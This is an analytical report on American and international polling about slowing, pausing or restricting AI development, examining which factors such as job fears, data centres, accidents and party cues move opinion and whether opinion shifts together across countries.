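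The growth was in strong opposition, which rose from 31% to 44%, while the share who were somewhat opposed fell from 18% to 16%. Opposition rose by 12 points among Democrats, 15 among Republicans and about 12 among heavy AI users, who are generally more optimistic about AI's effect on the country. The increase doesn't seem to have come with a rise in attention to AI, because the share who had heard at least a moderate amount about it was 78% in the spring and 76% in the summer.

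Many Americans can therefore change their minds about something connected with AI within four months, and feel strongly about it. This is good evidence against the idea that opinion on AI barely moves. But the question was about construction near people's homes, and a campaigner for a pause who cited the 12-point change would have to explain why the same people's views on regulation moved so little.

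### Questions about slowing or banning AI

Pollsters have repeated very few questions about restricting AI development itself. The closest is about a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI that has feelings or experiences. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, began in 2021. Pauketat and colleagues report support of 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in November and December 2024, the latest wave with published results.

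The percentages behind this apparently steady rise may not have the same base, because the 2024 figure appears to exclude people who had no opinion. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* puts support in 2023 at 70%, eight points above the other figure for that year, probably because it also excludes people with no opinion. On that basis, support would have fallen by four points between 2023 and 2024. A ban on sentient AI is also different from a ban on superintelligence, since a system could exceed human ability without feeling anything.

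AIMS asked about the pace of AI only in a supplement that the Sentience Institute ran between May and July 2023. In it, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine, 2.5% said it was too slow and 19% were uncertain. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) also reports 63% support for banning AI that is smarter than humans. The institute meant the supplement as a one-time survey, so neither figure can be compared with a later one yet. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions that the institute ran another wave and a new supplement in 2025, but the institute had not published the results by January 2026.

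Comparable opinion data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics. It points to two YouGov questions as exceptions, one on whether workers worry about automation of their own jobs and the other on whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Neither question covers what anyone should do in response.

No known poll has repeated YouGov's April 2023 question about a six-month pause, and no pollster is known to have asked any pause question twice in the same words between September and December 2026. Nobody can therefore tell from repeated polls whether public support for a pause has risen or fallen since 2023, or since the company leaders changed their positions.

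### Before and after the summer of 2026

Most of the repeated surveys ended too early to capture any effect of the events that began in July. Pew's last interviews were on 28 June, and Annenberg's were on 19 July, nine days before the employees' letter. Rutgers interviewed people from 5 July to 1 August, so its sample mixes people who had heard about the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident with people who couldn't have.

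The best substitute is a group of similar questions about whether AI is developing too fast. In January, Fox News found that 59% of voters thought so, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*. YouGov (2026) found 71% in a poll on 9–11 May and 65% in another that ended on 1 June. Only the AP-NORC poll, which Labow reports, was taken after September's calls for a slowdown.

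| Poll | Date | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMS supplement | May–July 2023 | 49% | 30% | 2.5% | 19% |
| Fox News | January 2026 | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | about 12% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

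A dash means that the published answers leave almost no room for people who weren't sure.

The two YouGov polls show how much the answer options matter. The share saying "too fast" fell by six points in three weeks, which is unlikely to be because Americans became calmer about AI. The main visible difference is that about 12% of people in the later poll didn't take a position. Judging by the earlier poll, they would probably have split fairly evenly between "too fast" and "about right" if they had had to choose.

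This affects the comparison between Pew's 63% in February and AP-NORC's 64% in September, because 16% of Pew's respondents said they were not sure and almost none of AP-NORC's did. If Pew's undecided respondents had been made to choose, the 63% could only have increased, and if they had split as YouGov's seem to have done, it would have been about 71%. On that estimate, the share worried about the pace was about seven points lower in September than in February, rather than almost unchanged.

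That isn't good evidence of a fall. AP-NORC asked specifically about AI in the United States, and people may be more comfortable with a fast pace at home. The two organisations also use separate panels. Still, the comparison doesn't support the idea that the July incident and the September appeals convinced many more Americans that AI was moving too fast. If those events had raised the share by 15 points, differences in wording would have had to offset nearly all of the increase.

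The change since 2023 looks more substantial. Pew's "too quickly" figure is 14 points above the AIMS figure, and the undecided shares are fairly similar, at 16% and 19%. However, AIMS offered "fine" where Pew offered "about the right pace", and the two surveys drew their samples from different sources. A rise since mid-2023 is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

Jones's daily survey could show more precisely whether the summer made a difference, since he planned to continue it until at least June 2027. In June, before the incident, he extended the existing trend and published a prediction of +0.01 for December 2026. An average well below that would suggest that support for AI development had started falling faster than before July.

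## What moves opinion on restricting AI

A daily survey such as Jones's could help show why opinion changed as well as when, because it keeps running through unexpected events. No known study of AI has used a survey this way, and most explanations of the changes since 2023 rest on weaker evidence.

### Telling a cause from a coincidence

If an accident happens while a survey is under way, researchers can compare people who answered just before it with people who answered just after. Nobody chose their interview date with the accident in mind, so the two groups should be alike except for what they had heard. The estimate is

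$$\text{effect} = (\text{average after} - \text{average before}) - \text{change expected anyway}$$

Support for AI development was already falling in Jones's survey, so average support should have been about 0.08 points lower in the month after the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident than in the month before, even if the incident changed nobody's mind. A comparison of the two months would have a margin of error of about 0.26 points, so it could reliably detect only an effect at least as large as several months of the existing decline. It would also include reactions to other events in the same weeks, such as the employees' letter.

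In a randomised message experiment, researchers decide by lot who reads a message and who doesn't, so chance and the message are the only explanations for a difference between the groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $d$ in a share $p$, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people. If 65% support a pause, detecting a five-point change takes about 1,400 people per group. The weakness of these experiments is that participants read the message carefully, hear nobody argue against it and usually answer within minutes.

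A panel survey shows that the same people changed their minds, but not why, since they all lived through the same months. It gives better evidence about causes when something happens to only some members, such as a layoff or the arrival of a data centre, because researchers can compare those members with the rest.

### Perceived risk and trust

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of who wants to restrict AI. It analysed the 2023 AIMS supplement, which had 1,099 respondents. Support for a slowdown was the average of three answers on a scale from 1 to 7: support for public campaigns to slow AI down, support for government regulation that slows it down, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). Support for bans was the average of three more answers, about banning AI smarter than humans, data centres large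 enough to train it, and sentient AI. The averages were 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for bans, both slightly above the midpoint.

Bullock and colleagues measured perceived risk using four statements about harms ranging from personal harm to human extinction. After adjusting for trust and demographics, they found that people one standard deviation higher on perceived risk were 0.49 standard deviations higher on support for slowing AI and 0.59 higher on support for banning it. These differences are roughly 0.8 points and 1 point on the seven-point scale. Trust was more weakly associated with support for the two policies. People who trusted AI technology were less supportive of both, while people who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive.

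The link between seeing AI as risky and wanting to ban it does not show that frightening people about AI makes them want a ban. Someone who already dislikes AI may agree that it is dangerous because they want it banned, and a general distrust of technology could produce both answers. Some people also agree with almost any statement. A person who strongly agreed with every statement would score 7 on risk and 7 on bans but only 5 on slowing down, because the slowing-down score includes a reversed question. That alone might explain why risk was more strongly linked to support for bans than to support for slowing down.

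The link between trust in government and support for a slowdown depends heavily on the adjustments. On the one question that asked directly about a slowdown, people with more trust in government were *less* likely to support it, with a correlation of −0.28. Once Bullock and colleagues adjusted for perceived risk, trust in companies and trust in AI, the link became slightly positive, at 0.08. Because the survey was taken at one moment, we can't tell which figure is closer to the effect of trust, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not test causation. The link may not have lasted. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026 Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI, although they are the party that wants more regulation.

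### Fear for jobs

The best experiment on any of the proposed causes is about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictitious politician who predicted that AI and automation would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none.

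Among those who read nothing, 64% said politicians should intervene on automation and AI. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences between the three countries. But about 900 people per country read the pessimistic statement, which gives each national estimate a margin of error of about four points, so the effect could have been noticeably larger in one country than in another.

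When 2,991 of the participants answered again about two months later, the groups no longer differed. If people dropped out evenly across the groups, the second round could have missed a lasting effect of three points, but it would probably have detected one as large as the original. The pessimistic statement also didn't make people more willing to sign a petition about AI. Across the whole experiment, 43% said they would sign one but only about 3% did, so survey answers can greatly overstate what people will do.

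Wanting politicians to intervene is also very different from wanting a pause. The survey offered nine policies, including a higher minimum wage, a tax on robots and stronger regulation of AI and social media, but not a halt to AI development. Support for regulation rose slightly whichever statement people read, even the optimistic one. Some may have been reacting simply to a politician talking about AI.

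A threat to someone's own job may have a different effect from a speech about the economy. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues in which workers watched videos of AI performing the main task of their occupation. The videos affected their support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Outside experiments, fear for jobs is widespread and growing. Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 79% of people were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI-driven job losses. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share expecting fewer jobs was seven points higher than in 2024, but general concern about AI had hardly moved. If fear for jobs were the main reason Americans were uneasy about AI, we would expect the two to rise together.

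### Data centres and electricity bills

Data centres are the clearest example of how local conditions can change opinion on restricting AI. They use a lot of electricity, and people who live nearby may expect higher bills, noise or blackouts. In a poll that RealClearPolling described in February 2026, 29% of respondents named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% named blackouts and 21% named job losses.

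In the Annenberg panel, opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points in four months, while demand for regulation barely changed. This is good evidence that worry about data centres can grow without a similar rise in demand for regulation. Opposition rose in both parties, so party signals are an unlikely explanation. The panel does not show whether people were responding to their own bills, a data centre planned nearby or news about other towns.

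Some of the opposition to data centres is about their location. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov found that 60% of adults opposed a data centre in their community and 48% thought new data centres were bad for the country. At least 12% of adults therefore opposed one nearby without thinking them bad for the country.

Even on data centres, people prefer conditions to a halt. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* compared two messages. A promise to build data centres while protecting consumers and making technology companies pay their share scored a net +44. A call to "slow or stop" construction scored +4, even though it included claims that data centres raise costs, harm people's health and make billionaires richer. The AI Policy Institute similarly found that most voters prefer safety standards to a pause.

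### Accidents, warnings and the China argument

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show how they felt about a script on AI risk (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). The late July script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the August groups, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Engagious reports that this had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future risks no longer sounded like scaremongering.

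This is the most direct evidence that a real accident persuades people whom warnings don't. But the August groups were made up of different people, and the firm had changed other parts of the script. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising, and it admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Either change could have made the script more persuasive. The firm published no effect sizes, and focus groups are too small to give reliable ones.

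Most of the August participants had never heard of the incident, which may explain why an event that horrified people in a focus group had little visible effect on national polls. In a hypothetical case where a quarter of adults heard what happened and a fifth of them changed their minds, national opinion would move by five points. Differences in wording between two polls could easily hide a change that small.

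People who choose to listen to a warning at length can change their minds a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book event, which included a talk and a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards, and people who had known less about the subject moved more. This audience was not typical of the public, because most people do not go to book events about AI risk and the median estimate was already 50% before the event.

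Short warnings appear to have less effect. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had 1,063 Americans compare 18 messages, four at a time, and pick the ones most and least likely to make them act (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Messages about jobs did best, followed by children, and messages about existential risk did worst. They also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low after the 2023 open letter, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025, after news of suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers work for advocacy organisations that want to know what to campaign on. Their method ranks messages but doesn't measure whether any of them changes opinions, so even the lowest-ranked message could still persuade people. They also ran the test nine months before the July incident.

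Polls from 2023 give a rough idea of how much endorsements by well-known people affect support for a pause. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* reports that YouGov found 58% to 61% support, depending on the framing, when its question mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51% when its question mentioned "some" leaders. (YouGov's much larger poll in April 2023 found 69%.) Rethink Priorities' lower figure may have little to do with the number of leaders, because it also worded its question more neutrally and let people say they neither supported nor opposed a pause.

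No known experiment has randomly given people a risk message, an expert endorsement or the argument about China and then measured their support for a pause. For the China argument, the nearest substitute is a poll question that makes every respondent consider it. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* (2026) reports that in April most voters chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In June, Pew Research Center found that only 43% of adults thought it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. These results suggest that the argument is not decisive for most people, but they don't show how many supporters of a pause would change their minds after hearing it. Measuring that would require a poll that mentioned China to a random half of its sample.

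Some conservative men in Engagious's groups worried that nothing would bind China if America regulated itself. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, so their objection was to America acting alone.

### Using AI, and the turn among young adults

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, tested how using generative AI affects people's attitudes by randomly assigning some of 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom to try it. Those who tried it became more positive about the technology and felt no more at risk of losing their jobs. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy.

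American surveys show the same pattern, though people who dislike AI are also less likely to try it. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026) reports that 62% of those who had seen AI in use but had never used it themselves expected its effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative, compared with 47% of all adults.

Growing use is therefore a poor explanation for why opinion of AI has recently worsened. Quinnipiac University found that Americans were using AI more while becoming more negative about it. Unless months of use affect opinion very differently from one session in an experiment, something else must have outweighed the effect of use.

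Fear of job losses is the most likely reason more people under 30 came to see AI as harmful between 2025 and 2026. Over that period, Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. The share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 30% to 20%. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also connects rising concern among the young with fear for jobs.

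Data centres can't easily explain why young people's view of AI worsened. YouGov found that 50% of adults under 30 opposed having one nearby, compared with 62% of older people. Expected job losses don't fully explain it either. The share of people aged 45 to 59 who expect job losses rose nine points to 84%, but their view of AI's overall harm did not worsen as much as young people's did. Perhaps job losses frighten people more when they are looking for their first job. Gallup's results fit that idea but don't test it.

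### Is AI becoming a party issue?

People who know little about a subject often take cues from their party's leaders. AI policy lacked such cues at first. *How new issues become polarized*, a study of American state legislators, found broad support in both parties for early AI policy and attributed it to the subject being too new to have settled coalitions or party positions. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that support for regulation among local officials rose between 2022 and 2023. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but by 2023 most of them also favoured regulation.

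Party leaders have since taken clearer positions. The Schneier on Security blog essay *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (2026) argues that Trump divided the parties on AI in December 2025 with an executive order against state regulation. On 13 September 2026 he rejected a slowdown outright. If Republican voters followed him, they should have become less worried about the pace of AI while Democrats did not.

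At first sight they did. The table shows the share of each group who said AI was developing too fast. The May figures come from YouGov's *Most Americans say artificial intelligence (AI) development moving too fast* (2026).

| Poll | Date | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 points |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 points |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

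The two earlier polls averaged 74% for Democrats and 67% for Republicans. By September, the figure was 2 points higher for Democrats and 13 points lower for Republicans, a relative shift of about 15 points. That is too large to be explained by sampling error. If switching from YouGov to AP-NORC affected both parties equally, the switch doesn't explain the relative shift either.

There is good reason to doubt that it did. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI "in the U.S.", and Republicans may be more relaxed about American AI under a Republican president. A related question had also shown a gap of this size earlier. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that in February and March, half a year before Trump's refusal, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Those figures are almost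 identical to the September ones. Trump may have widened the gap in September, but the polls can't separate his influence from the change of pollster.

The parties had been diverging for longer than that. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Republicans and Democrats viewed AI companies about equally favourably in 2024 and very differently by May 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61% between 2023 and 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Nearly all of this division came from liberals becoming more worried, which we wouldn't expect if Trump were mainly reassuring his own side. Liberals may have been reacting against him and the companies he favours, or believed the executives' warnings that left conservatives in the focus groups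 unmoved.

Several days after Trump's refusal, a poll described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. But in the Data for Progress poll that month, a majority of Republicans still supported the Sanders–Casar bill to restrict AI, and the gap between the parties was only nine points.

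Voters also see less difference between the parties on AI than on older issues. In its spring survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 24% said she would have done about the same, the highest share for any of the eight. Even so, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans thought she would have done better. That was the smallest partisan gap in the survey, so the parties could split over a pause even if AI became no more divisive than an ordinary issue.

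### Which causes cross borders

Fear for jobs, AI accidents and warnings from company leaders may move opinion in many countries, because people in those countries use the same models and read much of the same news. Data centres and political parties' positions on AI mainly affect opinion within one country. Personal use of AI is growing in many countries, but the British experiment suggests that it makes people friendlier to AI. The table matches these causes to changes in American opinion and politics.

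| What changed | Most likely cause | Kind of cause | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about AI rose, December 2022 to August 2023 | The release of ChatGPT and the news coverage that followed | Shared | Moderate: the timing fits, and the rise came before the fights over data centres and the party split |
| More people expected harm and job losses, 2025 to 2026 | Fear for jobs | Mostly shared | Moderate for demand for intervention, weak for a pause |
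| Young adults turned against AI, 2024 to 2026 | Fear for jobs | Shared, but dependent on each country's job market | Weak to moderate: the two changed together |
| Opposition to local data centres rose, spring to summer 2026 | Construction and electricity costs | Local | Fairly strong that the cause was specific to data centres, weaker on which one |
| The parties drifted apart, 2024 to 2026 | Party signals and reactions against them | Local | Moderate for the drift, weak for any effect of Trump's refusal |
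| Company leaders backed limits, July to November 2026 | Faster AI progress and the July incident | Shared | Moderate: it rests largely on the leaders' own explanations |

The fastest well-measured change in public opinion has been on data centres, and it has the most local cause. Campaigners in other countries can learn more from the growing fear of job losses, because the same pessimistic statement about jobs had broadly similar effects in Germany, Italy and the United States. However, those effects disappeared within about two months.

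## Whether opinion on AI moves together across countries

Fear of losing jobs to AI and news of AI accidents can spread through many countries at once. If they change minds in each country they reach, surveys that repeat a question in several countries should find the answers moving in the same direction at about the same time. News stories about international polls mostly compare levels, meaning the share of people in each country who hold a view at one time, rather than changes over time. The invented figures below show why knowing one can mislead readers about the other.

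| Invented example | Worried in 2025 | Worried in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 60% | 70% | +10 |
| Country B, if it moves with A | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Country B, if it moves against A | 80% | 70% | −10 |

The 2026 figures alone are misleading in both cases. In the first, people in B seem calm compared with people in A, although worry grew by ten points in both countries. In the second, the countries look identical, although opinion is moving in opposite directions. Only the changes bear directly on whether a shift in one country is evidence of a shift in others. Levels still matter to politicians, because after the rise in the first case, most people in A are worried but only a minority in B are.

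### Levels of worry in 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026. In the median country, 37% were more concerned than excited about AI and 41% felt both equally, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Pew found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited that June, well above the median.

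Americans were even more pessimistic about jobs. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) reports that 71% of them expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, the third-highest share of the 37 countries. But other countries' views are also closest to Americans' on this subject. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about both jobs and economic inequality, and roughly seven in ten adults or more in Australia and South Korea also expected job losses over the next two decades. In several countries, including Canada, France, Sweden, India and Malaysia, adults under 35 were more afraid of losing jobs to AI than older people were. The turn against AI among young Americans could therefore have a cause that other countries share.

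People can worry about AI's effect on jobs and still think well of AI. In the spring 2026 AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos, 55% of South Koreans and 55% of Americans expected AI to make the job market worse. But 67% of South Koreans thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% of Americans (Ipsos, 2026). People in both countries could believe the same campaign message about jobs, but most South Koreans would weigh it against benefits that most Americans don't see.

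Survey results on AI depend heavily on the question. Five days after Pew published its results, Gallup published a survey of 37 countries. In 34 of them, more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in Western countries also expressed high levels of worry (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*). Pew's question sets concern against excitement, so a person who is hopeful but uneasy may choose "equally" or even "more concerned", yet could easily report positive feelings to Gallup. Campaigners on either side can find a large international survey that seems to support them.

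AI also ranks fairly high when pollsters ask people about their concerns for the future. In June 2026 the British research firm Public First published a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Germany, Japan, India, Nigeria and the United States. Just over a third placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between powerful countries (GZERO Media, 2026). That is close to the 35% of Americans who told AP-NORC in October that AI was among the most important issues for their vote. The resemblance may not mean much, because people can expect AI to become a problem within five years and still vote based on the cost of living now.

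Questions about trade-offs are closer to asking about a pause. In a 21-country survey that Google paid for, Ipsos (2026) found that people preferred encouraging advances through AI to protecting the industries it affects. This is some evidence against a large hidden demand for a halt, but the survey offered protecting industries as the alternative, not preventing accidents. When Americans had to choose between careful and rapid development, they chose careful by four to one, and people elsewhere might well do the same.

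In the AI Monitor, Ipsos also asked whether AI's potential benefits for society outweigh its environmental costs. Agreement was 34% in the United States, 33% in Britain and France, 32% in Germany and 26% in Canada. (The report's introduction puts agreement at two in three or more in every country, but its own table has an average of 49%.) Fights over data centres have so far been mostly in the United States, but these figures suggest that people in several other rich countries would be just as ready to object if companies built on the same scale near them.

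### Why some countries look calmer than they are

Ipsos asks people whether AI products make them nervous and, in a separate question, whether the products make them excited. In 2026, 63% of Indians and 61% of Thais said they were nervous, about twice the share in Japan (31%). Indians (79%) and Thais (77%) were also more likely than Japanese people (47%) to say they were excited. In all three countries, the excited share was 16 percentage points higher than the nervous share.

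Indians and Thais may have stronger feelings about AI in both directions, or they may just be more likely to agree with survey statements, a tendency known to vary between countries. Subtracting nervousness from enthusiasm removes most of that effect, and large differences remain: −33 in Britain, −31 in the United States, −4 in Germany and +34 in South Korea. So the contrast between nervous Americans and enthusiastic South Koreans is real, though some of the finer rankings may not be.

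Subtraction can't correct for differences in translation or for unrepresentative samples. If the word for "nervous" is stronger in one language than in another, fewer people will say they are nervous, even if they feel the same about AI. Ipsos interviews people under 75 online, so in countries where many people are not online, its samples contain too many graduates and city dwellers. Ipsos found that people with higher incomes were the least nervous and most positive about AI, so its figures for enthusiasm in India and Indonesia are probably too high.

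Americans and Italians were the most concerned about AI in the 25-country survey described in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). Only 16% of South Koreans and 19% of Indians were mainly concerned, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI's Global Impact*. But interviewers spoke to people abroad by telephone or face to face, while Americans answered through Pew's standing panel. People are often a little more positive when talking to an interviewer than when filling in a form. That could make Americans look unusually worried, though hardly by enough to explain the whole gap.

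Ipsos (2025) suggested that low trust in government could account for some of Americans' nervousness about AI. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of the 30 countries surveyed. Trust explains the levels of nervousness in Japan and Singapore less well. Only 32% of Japanese people trusted their government on AI, but they were the least nervous of all. In Singapore, 81% trusted the government, yet 58% were nervous.

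### One jump that every country shared

These habits matter little when comparing a country with itself over time, because a steady bias doesn't affect the measured change. Tracking change therefore requires less trust in the pollster than ranking countries does, but it requires asking the same question in the same countries in more than one year.

Averages for "the world" often fail that test. Pew Research Center's median for people more concerned than excited about AI rose from 34% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, but the 2025 survey covered only 25 countries, and the 12 added in 2026 could account for the whole increase. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows the global share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI rising from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025. In the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed every year from 2023 to 2026, the average for an identically worded question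 rose by only about 1.4 points between 2024 and 2025. A different list of countries or a different weighting would explain the gap.

No known survey has asked about a pause in several countries more than once. The closest subject is regulation. University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) compares countries on whether people think AI needs regulating and whether they think existing laws are adequate, but it too compares levels of opinion, not changes over time. The AI Monitor is the best source on changes, but it covers only general attitudes to AI.

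The clearest result in the Ipsos surveys is an early rise in nervousness about AI. Ipsos reports that in every country, more people were nervous in 2026 than in the first survey in 2022. Almost all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were conducted before and after ChatGPT's release. In the United States, concern rose 14 points on Pew's repeated question at about the same time.

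This is strong evidence that a shared cause can move opinion across countries with very different politics within about a year. Alternatively, a change in the Ipsos survey between 2022 and 2023, such as in the order of the questions, could have shifted the answers in every country without anyone becoming more nervous. Pew's separate result makes that unlikely for the United States, and there is no particular reason to suspect it elsewhere.

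### What happened after 2023

The table gives the AI Monitor's results for five countries. Each cell lists the percentages who agreed each year from 2023 to 2026, in order.

| Country | AI products make me nervous | They have more benefits than drawbacks | AI will make the job market better |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63, 64, 64, 64 | 37, 39, 42, 38 | 21, 21, 20, 18 |
| Great Britain | 65, 64, 61, 62 | 46, 46, 43, 38 | 21, 21, 20, 14 |
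| Germany | 46, 44, 46, 41 | 42, 47, 49, 37 | 20, 22, 21, 14 |
| Japan | 23, 25, 29, 31 | 52, 48, 48, 50 | 22, 18, 20, 17 |
| South Korea | 44, 40, 40, 40 | 66, 66, 67, 67 | 17, 19, 14, 14 |

Ipsos interviewed an average of about 735 people per country in 2026. With samples of that size, a change between two surveys has a margin of error of about five points when opinion is fairly evenly split, and somewhat more after weighting. Most of the changes in the table are smaller than that.

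Nervousness about AI did not move together across countries. Between 2023 and 2026 it rose by one point in the United States and eight in Japan, and fell by three in Britain, four in South Korea and five in Germany. Only the Japanese change is clearly outside the margin of error. Across all 28 countries, nervousness rose in 11, fell in 15 and stayed the same in two, and the average fell by less than a point. Ipsos' *The British reserve* calls Britain "a nation of nerves", which is true of the level of nervousness but could easily be misread as saying that it was rising.

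It helps to split each country's change into three parts:

$$\text{measured change} = \text{common change} + \text{local change} + \text{sampling error}$$

The common change is the average across countries, here about −0.8 points. Individual countries differed from that average with a standard deviation of 4.1 points. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.6. Variances add, so the local changes have a standard deviation of roughly

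$$\sqrt{4.1^2 - 2.6^2} \approx 3.2$$

points, or less if weighting made the samples noisier. After the jump of 2023, then, there was almost no common change in nervousness, and the local changes were modest too.

This is weak evidence against changes in opinion carrying over from one country to another, because American nervousness hardly changed either. We can't tell whether other countries would have followed a larger American change.

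The question about benefits and drawbacks is more useful, because the American figure rose twice and then fell. It also shows that levels can be misleading, since countries with similar figures can have had different trends. In 2026 Britain, Germany and the United States were all at 37% or 38%, but three years earlier Britain had been nine points above the United States. The British share fell steadily over that period, while the American share rose to 42% in 2025 and then fell. Several other American series also show opinion at its most favourable to AI in about the spring of 2025.

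In each of the three years, most of the other countries where the share changed moved in the same direction as the United States. From 2023 to 2024, the share rose by two points in the United States, and it also rose in 15 of the other 27 countries and fell in eight. From 2024 to 2025, the American share rose by three points, and the share rose in 15 other countries and fell in five. From 2025 to 2026, the American share fell by four points, and the share fell in 16 other countries and rose in seven. Excluding countries with no change, guessing each country's direction from the American one would have been right 46 times out of 66 (70%), compared with 50% for a coin toss.

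We would expect a modest link like this if some of the causes are shared. But the evidence is weak, because the American changes were all smaller than the margin of error and the data cover only three years. The direction of a change is also easier to predict than its size. In the last year, the American figure fell by four points, while the German figure fell by 12 and the Swedish figure rose by four.

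The German drop, from 49% to 37%, was the largest of any country that year, but it seems to reflect disappointment or boredom with AI rather than fear. Over the same 12 months, the share of Germans who were nervous about AI fell from 46% to 41%, and the share who were excited about it fell from 45% to 37%. The same may be true more widely, since excitement fell in 19 of the 28 countries and rose in eight, while nervousness fell in 14 and rose in eight. People who are losing interest in AI might accept a pause, but they have little reason to demand one.

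### Hopes for the job market fell almost everywhere

The best evidence that opinion has recently moved together across countries is about jobs. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of people who expected AI to make their country's job market better fell in 22 of the 28 countries, rose in three (Brazil, Chile and Colombia) and was unchanged in three. Singapore had the biggest fall, from 39% to 25%. The year before, the countries had not moved together: the share had risen in 12 and fallen in 15.

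Many of the individual falls are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why so many countries moved in the same direction. If each of the 25 countries that moved had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the probability of at least 22 falls would have been about 1 in 13,000.

The share who expected the job market to get *worse* also rose, from an average of 35% to 40%. The second survey added China, Israel and New Zealand, but their average was 41%, so adding them explains almost none of the rise.

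A change in how Ipsos ran the survey is again a possible explanation. If it had made everybody sound gloomier, though, it should also have affected another answer in the same list. The share who thought AI would make their *own* jobs better rose in 11 countries and fell in 11. But the share who thought AI would improve their entertainment, which has little to do with employment, fell in 21 countries and rose in six. So the fall in hope about the job market probably reflects a broader cooling towards AI as well as fear for jobs.

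Even so, this fits well with Americans' growing fear of job losses over the same year, and with the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. A shift in American opinion on jobs seems to be a reason to expect one in Germany or Britain, where hope for the job market fell by seven and six points respectively in a year. Among the subjects that pollsters have followed across countries, jobs are where the evidence is strongest that a change in one country tells us about others.

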